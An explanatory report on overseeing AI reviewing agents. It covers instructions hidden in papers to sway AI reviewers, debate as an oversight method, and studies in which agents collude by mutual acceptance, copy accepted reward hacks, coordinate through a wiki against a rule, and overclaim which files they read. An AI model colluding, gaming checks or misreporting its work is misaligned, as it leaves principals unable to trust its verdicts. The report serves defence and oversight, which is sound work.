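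Finding an error isn't enough if the error doesn't affect the verdict. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes an experiment with 60 papers in which researchers changed numbers to contradict the rest of the text. Three Claude models quoted the wrong numbers in their reviews but barely lowered their scores. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered the largest model's scores by about 6 points out of 100 and didn't change the smallest model's. The principal should therefore make essential facts a separate condition for passing, so that a high score for the argument can't compensate for a false figure.

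Agreement between agents also cannot replace a check. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### Injected instructions

An injected instruction may change a verdict without offering any argument about the work. The best-known cases are in research papers. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an audit in July 2025 found 18 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Wang and colleagues report that several of these papers were due for withdrawal. These are only the cases that came to light, so they don't show how common the practice is.

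*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on papers with injected text and found signs of its influence in every system's reviews. Average score changes don't show the full effect. The system with the smallest average change still had a standard deviation of 2.46 points under one scoring method and 1.85 under another, so some papers' scores moved a good deal. Another system was only mildly affected under one of the methods. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because the model that combined its reviews never received the injected text.

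Venues can forbid reviewers to use language models, as ICML did in 2025 to protect confidentiality. A ban removes the risk from injected instructions only if every reviewer obeys it. ICML's 2026 survey showed that some reviewers ignore such bans, so a venue has to assume that some submissions will reach a model. Where contributors can edit the reviewing agent's instructions, as with Copilot, a maintainer should personally approve any change to them. Injected instructions are also a risk in bargaining, where one side's messages go straight to the other side's agent.

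If a reviewing agent finds what looks like an injected instruction, it should pass the case to a person. An automatic rejection would be unfair to a contributor whose security paper quotes such text as an example, or whose agent copied it from somewhere else.

### When an opposing argument helps

A contributor normally presents only one side of the case, and one remedy is to add an opponent. In AI safety research, this is called *debate*: two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. An ordinary submission resembles consultancy because nobody argues against it.

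*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But debate's advantage seemed to depend heavily on what the judge could see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that Khan and colleagues found gains in 2024 when the judge could not read the passage in question, while Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when nothing was hidden. A reviewing agent can usually read the whole submission, so its situation is closer to the one in which Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other forms of oversight. Debate succeeded most often, but every method worked less well as the supervised model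 became stronger.

Elasky and colleagues then tested a setup close to ordinary review. One model attempted a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models they tried, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without much change in how often it rejected correct ones. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

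In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once the critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, particularly since the successful pairs were also the most capable. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a principal could get most of the benefit from one independent critique.

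Debate can also lower accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded judges' answers before and after the judges read a short debate about a scientific or technological development. Each question had two possible answers, and about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Statistically significant change |
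|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

People who heard from only one side did not improve. The two larger models were right 85% of the time before the debate, so it could correct fewer errors and was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. The small Gemma model ended up close to chance, which suggests that a weak reviewer may judge better without the arguments.

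Collaboration may suit weak judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by an average of 6.3% but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

Using several judges brings back the problem of majority following. Carro and colleagues told some judges to start with a true belief and others with a false one, then had them discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in only 8.6%. When panels of three identical models had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped in panels that mixed models and personas, where judges in the minority abandoned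 a correct answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. A principal who uses several reviewing agents should therefore collect each agent's verdict before it sees the others' verdicts, and allow discussion only if the agents run on different models.

### Judge first, read second

The principal can limit the influence of the contributor's arguments by controlling when the agent reads them. For a code change, the procedure could be:

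1. Give the reviewing agent the exact version under review, the project's requirements and any evidence the maintainer has collected. Withhold the description, the commit messages, the author's name and any earlier verdict. Record the agent's verdict and the evidence for each objection.
2. In a fresh session, give the agent the contributor's text and have it list every claim that could answer an objection or raise a new one.
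3. Test each claim against the code or an independent source. Send claims about the project's purpose or priorities to the maintainer.
4. Change the verdict only where a tested claim or a decision by the maintainer justifies it, and record which one. Mark every original objection as answered, waived or still open.

The same steps apply to each later reply. Melo and colleagues also recommend listing claims separately from testing them, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes acceptance depend only on checks that the answer has passed. The fresh session matters because an earlier verdict can sway a model, as Shahriar and colleagues found, and the agent's own first verdict might do the same. The fresh session can receive the objections as questions to settle, without the verdict.

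These experiments support individual steps of the procedure, but not the procedure as a whole. Without the description, the agent will sometimes reject a sensible change at first because it can't tell what the change is for. The second reading should correct many of these rejections, so a changed verdict isn't a bad sign in itself.

Some verdicts will also change by chance, and the maintainer can estimate how many by repeating the first step on a sample of submissions. Suppose 10% of rejections become acceptances when the agent rereads the code without the description, and 30% do after it reads the description. The description then accounts for about 20 of the 30 percentage points. The record should include a tested claim or a maintainer's decision to support each of those changes.

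Papers, bids and appeals need a different division, because much of what the agent judges is the text itself. A conference can withhold author names, the other reviews and the rebuttal until the agent has given its first verdict. A buyer can have the agent compare prices and confirm certificates before it opens the supplier's covering letter. In an appeal, the agent can apply the rule to the original post before it reads the user's argument. If the agent changes its verdict after reading the remaining material, and the record contains no tested claim to support the change, a person should decide the case. That person should start with the evidence rather than either agent's account of it, since agents can persuade people too.

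## How repeated dealings can turn into collusion

A contributor's argument can change the verdict on one submission. Two agents that deal with each other every week may also begin to collude implicitly, as the supplier's and buyer's agents did when they stopped challenging each other's deductions and invoices.

### Agreement, habit or shared error

A buyer who discovers a run of bad invoices can't tell from the approvals alone what went wrong, but can test for three possible explanations. The agents may have made an explicit agreement, they may have drifted into implicit collusion without one, or they may share an error that keeps the buyer's agent from recognising the fault and only looks like collusion.

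| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Search the agents' messages for an offer and a reply | One agent proposed leniency and the other agreed |
| Implicit collusion | Give the same invoices to a fresh copy of the buyer's agent, with no record of past dealings | The fresh copy objects to invoices that the regular agent approved |
| Shared error | Ask the fresh copy directly whether the invoices contain this kind of fault | The fresh copy still misses the fault |

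Verdicts vary by chance, so the buyer should repeat the tests with the fresh copy several times. Innocent-looking messages don't rule out an agreement either. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes cartels that agents form in ordinary language from collusion through steganography, which hides one message inside another. Searching the messages would probably reveal only the cartels formed in ordinary language.

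Agents may join an agreement if someone offers one. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a private channel or secret hints in two competitive games and told them these tools were unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time. A supplier's agent could likewise present collusion as a quicker way to settle invoices, so a buyer learns little from asking its own agent whether it would collude.

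### A supervisor who gains from silence

Economists studied the problem in human organisations long before AI agents existed. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper for a model published in 1986, describes an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can't tell which are faulty when paying for them, so the supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults.

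If the owner can see every payment between the other two, a fixed wage is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. The owner can then cut the worker's pay when the supervisor reports faults. The arrangement fails if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. If a bad report would cost the worker $100, the worker could pay the supervisor $60 to say nothing, and both would be better off.

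The supervisor will report honestly only if doing so earns them at least as much as the worker could offer for silence. In this example, the owner would have to pay $100 for a report of faults. But a supervisor paid for each report of faults has a reason to invent them, so a buyer who copies this remedy may get more false rejections.

In Tirole's most extreme case, the owner sees only that the parts arrived, and the supervisor becomes useless. The owner can do better by observing something linked to quality, such as customer returns, and basing the supervisor's pay on it.

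*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the possibility that the worker pays the supervisor to stop inspecting. A reviewing agent could likewise find a fault and leave it out of its report, or stop opening the attachments. A log of the files it read would reveal the unopened attachments but not the omitted fault.

Tirole expects most secret rewards to take some form other than money, and AI agents have several substitutes for a bribe. If both principals score their agents by how many files they close, each agent gains when the other accepts its work. An agent that remembers past dealings can return a favour, or just repeat what worked last time. Two copies of the same model may not even need to trade favours, because their shared training may lead them to the same course of action.

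### When mutual acceptance lasts

Suppose two agents judge each other's work in every round. Each receives *a* if both accept and *c* if both reject. If only one rejects, it receives *b*, where *b* is larger than *a* and *a* is larger than *c*. The buyer's agent might earn *b* by querying an invoice and getting credit for the saving, while the supplier's agent still accepts the buyer's deductions.

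The supplier's agent then retaliates by disputing everything from the next round on, and the buyer's agent does the same. Whether the one-off gain is worth it depends on *δ*, the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with this one. *δ* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower if the agent cares less about later rounds or if the dealings may soon end.

- Accepting in every round is worth *a* + *δa* + *δ*²*a* + …, which equals *a* / (1 − *δ*).
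- Rejecting now is worth *b* + *δc* / (1 − *δ*).

Accepting is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *c*)

With *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the threshold is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third. At *δ* = 0.5, accepting is worth 6 and rejecting is worth 5, so the habit lasts. At *δ* = 0.2, accepting is worth 3.75 and rejecting is worth 4.25, so it breaks down. Both agents have to meet the condition, since either can end the arrangement.

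Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same condition for two sellers. They also consider what happens if an agent may not notice that the other has broken the pattern. Let *ρ* be the chance that it notices. The threshold becomes

(*b* − *a*) / [(*b* − *a*) + *ρ*(*a* − *c*)]

Retaliation is less of a threat when the other agent may never find out. With the same payoffs, the threshold rises from one third to one half if that agent notices half the time, and to two thirds if it notices a quarter of the time.

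Mutual acceptance needs no threat if an agent gains nothing by rejecting, because *b* is then no larger than *a* and the threshold is zero or below. A buyer may create this situation by scoring an agent only on how quickly it closes files.

An ordinary pull request fits the model less well, because only one side judges the other's work. The contributor's agent has to offer something else in return, such as quick agreement with the maintainer's minor requests. Language models also may not weigh future rounds this way, so experiments are needed to test whether a habit persists.

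### A habit that outlasted its reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what ends mutual acceptance once it has formed. The experiment used a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had devised, in which two agents called Alice and Bob check each other's work. Each episode has four steps:

1. Each agent tests a different Python function against its specification and records whether it has a bug.
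2. The agents exchange evidence in two rounds of messages, each of at most 200 characters.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows acceptance only on the basis of the other agent's complete log, which lists everything it did with its tools.
4. Each agent learns its reward and writes a private reflection, which stays in its memory.

The logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and never fit in the messages, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. But each agent earned 10 points when its verdict matched the truth about the other's work, and accepting usually earned the points. Cahyono called an episode collusive if both agents accepted, and treated the habit as formed once this happened twice.

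Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. The study used 45 saved histories, 15 from each of three models, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after the habit formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
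| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted, so the reward started the habit, but the agents' memories were enough to sustain it. Deleting only part of the memory did not reliably end the habit. Cahyono deleted the messages, the private reflections and the reasons for past verdicts one at a time, and the habit survived in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

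The repeated-game condition doesn't explain this persistence. An agent could earn points for accepting good work whatever its partner did, so the pair needed no threat of retaliation. After the reward stopped, accepting earned nothing, yet most pairs continued. One Gemini agent wrote, "Past experience shows strict adherence led to failure", and then accepted. Written reasoning may not reveal what caused a decision, but the memory wipes also suggest that the agents were following precedent.

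Cahyono replaced one partner by wiping its memory. With the reward stopped, that agent rejected everything, so the pair never colluded. The partner that kept its memory still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

While the reward remained in place, the habit often came back. Within five episodes, it returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one newcomer, compared with 2 of 15 runs where it formed between two new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs developed the habit in every run in both cases. The habit still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

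Repairing the channel worked far better. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The agents were still able and willing to check, and they went back to the rule as soon as they could follow it.

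This makes the behaviour look less sinister than the word "collusion" suggests. Accepting a good summary is a reasonable response to an impossible rule, as Cahyono acknowledges. In a side test, GPT-6-Luna agents that had been accepting each other's summaries had 60 chances to lie to an auditor to protect a partner, and never did. When a partner submitted wrong work, admitted it might be wrong and asked for a favour, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases.

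These results come from one artificial game between peers, not between agents for a buyer and a supplier with opposed interests. Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and each agent could read its whole history, which a deployed agent may not be able to do. In a small test with a different task, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped nearly ended its collusion, leaving 1 collusive episode out of 25. The percentages therefore don't show how often real reviewing agents collude or how long they would continue.

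### How one accepted cheat spreads

An agent can also pick up a bad habit from work that a reviewer accepted from someone else. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an agent could report the faulty test instead. Agents in teams could read their teammates' submissions, usually with a label saying whether an automatic check had accepted them.

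In the main model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% of agents that saw only honest work. When Vaid kept the code the same but added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection, because the rejected work still showed other agents how to pass the faulty test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

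Warnings worked better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had no label, 20% of the agents that saw it cheated. When the cheat had already been accepted, the same warning left the rate at 82%.

Nobody on the reviewing side gained anything, so these agents weren't colluding with a reviewer. But the experiments suggest how a single false acceptance could do wider damage. Contributors' agents can read a public project's merged changes and closed pull requests, so they might use both as examples of what gets through.

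Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a test that honest code couldn't pass. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Choosing Claude still isn't a dependable remedy, because in another study Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

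The habit sometimes faded when the task changed. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

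### Copies that find each other without a message

Agents can sometimes coordinate without shared memory. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model a four-question quiz. Each copy had the answers to two of the questions, and the rules forbade sharing answers. The copies could all edit a wiki, but it had no search or list of pages, so one copy could read another's note only by guessing the exact title of its page. Nobody told the copies that the other players were the same model.

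The researchers measured how often a copy that lacked an answer took it from another copy's page. Averaged over five models, copies did so 17% of the time with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. The copies passed information through the wiki, but they had no contact when choosing where to meet. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B picked the same page title 64% of the time, and two copies of Qwen3-8B did so 30% of the time. A Gemma copy and a Qwen copy matched only about 5% of the time.

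Groups that mixed the two models accordingly shared fewer answers than the average of the single-model groups. The rule against sharing reduced it in 8 of 14 models, but Gemma copies in groups of 16 still took forbidden answers 73% of the times they could. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never took answers under the rule, but took them 55% of the times they could without it, so they were able to coordinate but obeyed the rule.

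A contributing agent and a reviewing agent are only a pair, and pairs averaged 17%. A code review is also very different from this quiz. The result still exposes a weakness in the test for implicit collusion, because if two copies coordinate due to their common training, a fresh copy may approve the same bad invoices as the regular agent. A buyer who suspects this can ask the fresh copy directly about the fault. If it recognises the fault when asked but approves the invoice in an ordinary review, a shared blind spot is unlikely to be the cause. A model from another family can then review the same invoices for comparison.

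### Evidence that collusion is fragile

Other experiments suggest that coordination between agents breaks down easily when they differ. Keppo and colleagues had agents set prices over up to 1,000 rounds. Two identical agents that both valued future profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% if one agent cared only about the current round, and 7% if one couldn't see the other's past prices. Five identical agents never settled into stable collusion, and their prices ended 3% above the competitive level.

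Running one agent on a smaller model hardly helped, as prices still rose by 21%. The larger model set the price and the smaller one learned to follow it. A weaker reviewing agent may therefore be as easy to draw into collusion as a strong one.

Differences between agents also gave less protection with GPT-5-mini, the newer model the researchers tried. Two identical agents raised prices by 57%, and prices still rose by 36% when one agent cared only about the current round and by 42% when one couldn't see the other's prices. Telling both agents to avoid collusion worked much better and brought prices below the competitive level. These results come from five runs of each condition.

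Keppo and colleagues introduced the differences before any collusion had formed, while Cahyono intervened afterwards, which may partly explain why the habit looks fragile in one study and durable in the other. The incentives also differ. A seller can always gain in the short term by undercutting a high price, so *b* is larger than *a* and sellers always have a reason to break a pricing arrangement. Alice and Bob usually gained nothing by rejecting. Review is often more like their game than like pricing, because an agent that queries an invoice creates work for itself and may get no credit.

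### Choosing an arrangement that resists collusion

The first check is whether an honest agent can follow the rules. If a buyer's agent must see a signed delivery note but the invoicing system strips out attachments, the agent will either reject every invoice or start ignoring the rule. The buyer should restore the attachments and let the agent escalate any invoice it can't verify.

Giving agents a way to report a bad rule isn't enough if the rule stays in force. Vaid's agents could report the faulty test, but most of those that saw a cheat get accepted copied it. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in one model but only from 95% to 81% in another.

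The buyer should also avoid rewarding acceptance, for example by scoring an agent on the number of invoices it clears. In the earlier example, lowering *a* from 3 to 2 raises the threshold for lasting collusion from one third to two thirds. Rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough, because Cahyono's agents received points for them. If 90% of invoices are sound, an agent that approves every one is right 90% of the time. The buyer should therefore score false acceptances and false rejections separately, by comparing each verdict with what later turns out to be true.

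The buyer can control what its own agent remembers, even though it can't change how the supplier rewards the other agent. Starting a fresh session for each invoice prevents the buyer's agent from forming a habit of leniency. In Cahyono's game, the newcomer always rejected in its first episode, even when the reward was active and its partner remembered everything.

A fresh agent will have no record that the supplier billed twice for the same delivery in March, so the buyer can keep a file of contract terms, agreed prices and proven errors, with a person approving each entry. The file should leave out earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, since these helped the habit persist in GPT-6-Luna. Two reviewing agents that use the same record of past verdicts share a memory, even if they run on different models.

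Rotation is an older remedy. Tirole argues that long relationships make it easier to enforce a secret arrangement, and that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Suppose the buyer picks one of five reviewing agents at random for each round. With *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the threshold for any one pair rises from 0.33 to about 0.71, because the two agents meet in only a fifth of later rounds.

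Agents that give the future a lot of weight could still collude despite rotation, particularly if they remember each other between meetings. Rotation helps even less if the supplier's agent can't tell the five apart and treats them as one partner. It is most useful when agents need to keep some memory, such as when handling a long dispute. If the buyer already starts a fresh session for each invoice, rotating copies of the same model adds little.

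Rotating between models from different families may help against the kind of coordination that Tan and colleagues observed. It is a weaker defence against a habit that agents learn from rewards, since such a habit returned in most of Cahyono's mixed pairs.

Human institutions also punish collusion and offer leniency to those who confess, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers how to adapt such measures to AI agents. Cahyono's penalties show that a sanction may achieve little if the agent doesn't know what it is for. An instruction not to collude is easy to add and worked well with GPT-5-mini, but Tan and colleagues' results show that agents may break such a rule, so the buyer shouldn't rely on it alone.

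If a habit has already formed, changing the reward or replacing the supplier's contact may not end it. The buyer should fix whatever made the rule hard to follow, wipe the reviewing agent's whole memory of the dealings, and have a fresh agent check the invoices that the old one approved. The buyer should also remove any approval it reverses from the examples that agents can read. Vaid didn't test whether removal stops a cheat from spreading, but most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that an audit had reversed its approval.

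## Testing what the reviewing agent catches

A reviewing agent that never colludes may still miss much of the bad work it reads. Its principal can measure how much it misses by giving it submissions with known faults. Judging the agent by how helpful its comments look is a poor substitute for this test. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewing agents on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a known defect into an open-source project. Language models rated 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the agent found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best agents found about a third.

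### A test with known answers

A maintainer could test a reviewing agent as follows:

1. Collect good submissions as well as bad ones. The project's own history is a good source of bad ones. Pereira and colleagues started from bug fixes and used Git's record of who last changed each line to find the pull request that had introduced the bug.
2. For each bad submission, write down the fault the agent should find.
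3. Run the agent with the model, instructions and tools it will have in use. Hide the answers, including any later version of the code that contains the fix.
4. Count false acceptances and false rejections separately, and check whether each correct rejection names the real fault.
5. Read every verdict that disagrees with the answer key, and a sample of those that agree, because the key may be wrong.
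6. Repeat the test whenever either side changes its model.

The third step matters because small changes in the set-up can change the results a lot. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed hardware designs written as code, and three became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when told to trace the logic and give their reasons before the verdict. In a test on scientific code, Dong changed only the task description, so that it named the one step under review instead of opening with the whole problem. False rejections fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, but the share of faulty programs the agent caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

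An agent can also reject a bad submission for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of Mahmud's faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. It rejected 41% of the correct designs too, so some of its catches were probably luck.

The maintainer should also log which files the agent opens, because the agent's account of what it read may be false. In an example from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reported that it had read about 100 configuration files in full, but it had never opened 22 of them, including the one with the planted fault.

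A maintainer often can't tell when a model has changed. Contributors can switch agents without saying so, and GitHub chooses the models behind Copilot's reviewer. It is therefore safer to also repeat the test on a schedule, adding any faults that have got through review since the last run.

### Three Claude models and 90 patches

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. The results are unflattering to AI review, although Shen and Zhang have an interest in it looking good. Shen develops Trust My Bot, software for running coding agents that includes an AI review step, and Zhang also belongs to the project.

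All 90 patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The researchers at first labeled a patch wrong if it failed stricter tests from another project, SWE-ABS, which were based on the official fixes. After the reviews, they checked all 90 labels against written rules. They changed eight patches from wrong to correct, mostly because the stricter test required a detail that wasn't in the issue, such as the name of a helper function. They changed three from correct to wrong because the official fix handled an input that the patch didn't. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

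Each model reviewed every patch once each at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the issue and the code and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the stricter tests.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
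|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

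The reviewing agent accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. All three models did better at high effort than at low, though Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Only the Opus tests followed a publicly registered plan.

Raising Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches, at about $0.41 for each additional catch. Going from medium to high caught one more, for $2.30. Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong patches, two fewer than Opus at medium, for about 8% of the cost. The sample was too small to show that the two are equally good, but a project with little money could reasonably try Haiku first.

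Opus's low-effort results on correct patches may overstate how well it reviews them. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus accepted the patch without any recorded thinking. Twelve of those patches were correct, so an agent that accepted them without checking would have received the same credit.

Across all nine settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the written feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it described part of it. Claude models did this counting, and no person checked it. A maintainer who reads only the verdict misses this information. One remedy would be to escalate any acceptance that mentions a functional problem. The researchers didn't count how often the models raised such problems when they accepted correct patches, so it isn't clear how many needless escalations this would cause.

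### The doubt over 32 patches

The 45% figure may be too harsh. After the Opus reviews, a Claude model judged whether each issue required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Its verdict was yes for 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32, and unclear for 14. The remaining three had no failing test to judge.

Leaving out the 32 doubtful patches lowers the false acceptance rates at high effort to 8 of 23 for Opus (35%), 9 of 23 for Sonnet (39%) and 11 of 23 for Haiku (48%). These rates are still high, but with so few patches there is no longer clear evidence that high effort beats low effort for any of the models. Django's official fixes included the disputed behaviour, so the maintainers may have wanted it without saying so in the issue. If so, accepting a patch without it was still a false acceptance, though the agent could hardly have known.

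The patches may also have been too familiar to Opus. Given only the text of an issue, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fix that it couldn't have copied from that text. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix, compared with 31% when it could recall only part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it recalled, or the issues whose whole fix it could recall may have been harder to review. Testing with recent or private submissions would avoid this problem.

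The pattern of errors can reverse for a different kind of work. Eleven of the 12 models in Mahmud's study accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty hardware designs, but each of the 12 rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, which was in both studies, accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty hardware designs but 51–78% of the wrong Django patches.

A likely reason is that the Django patches had already passed one set of tests, as agents' submissions usually have, while the faulty hardware designs had failed theirs. A maintainer should therefore mainly test the reviewer on faults that the project's own tests miss.

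### How much of the accepted work is bad

If *w* is the share of submissions that are bad, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

share of accepted work that is bad = *wa* / [*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)]

The SWE-ABS tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. Suppose Opus, at high effort, reviews 1,000 submissions with the same share of bad work. Its false acceptance rate is 45.5% (25/55), and its false rejection rate is 5.7% (2/35).

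| | Bad | Good | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 167 | 833 | 16.7% |
| Accepted | 76 | 785 | 8.8% |
| Rejected | 91 | 48 | 65% |

The review roughly halves the share of bad work, but about one in eleven accepted submissions is still bad. The agent rejects only 5.7% of good submissions, but these are so much more common than bad ones that about a third of its rejections are mistakes.

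To improve the accepted work, the maintainer should focus on reducing false acceptances. Halving them would cut the share of accepted work that is bad from 8.8% to 4.6%, while eliminating every false rejection would cut it only to 8.4%. Reducing false rejections would still matter to the 48 contributors whose good work the agent refused.

If half of the 1,000 were bad, 32.5% of the accepted work would be bad with the same agent.

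These figures are also uncertain because the test included only 55 wrong patches. The 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 33% to 58%. That range alone would put the share of accepted work that is bad anywhere from about 7% to 11%.

### Auditing accepted work

The calculation above needs an estimate of how much bad work arrives, which most projects don't have. A principal can instead measure the accepted work directly by having someone carefully examine a random sample of it.

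If a share *p* of accepted submissions is bad, the probability that *n* random audits find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact upper limit on how common a side effect could be when no patient in a medical trial has had it. The same reasoning applies to a project's audits. If a project audits 300 accepted submissions and finds none bad, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of accepted submissions are bad. With only 30 audits, that limit rises to about 10%.

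A few clean audits are therefore weak evidence. In the Django example, where 8.8% of the accepted work is bad, ten random audits would all come back clean about 40% of the time. If the auditor finds a fault, the limit rises, to about 1.6% for one bad submission in 300.

The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every bad submission. If the auditor notices only 60%, 300 clean audits support a limit of about 1.7% instead of 1%. An auditor who starts from the reviewing agent's summary may well miss what the agent missed, so they should start from the submission itself.

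The sample must also be representative of the work the principal applies the result to. If 200 of the 300 audited changes come from one careful contributor, the audits provide little evidence about anyone else's work. The count should start again after either side changes its model, because the earlier audits tested a different pair of agents. A small project may never have enough people to complete 300 audits. It could audit 30 changes to its most sensitive code instead, but the 10% limit would then apply only to that kind of change.

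### Faults that two reviewers both missed

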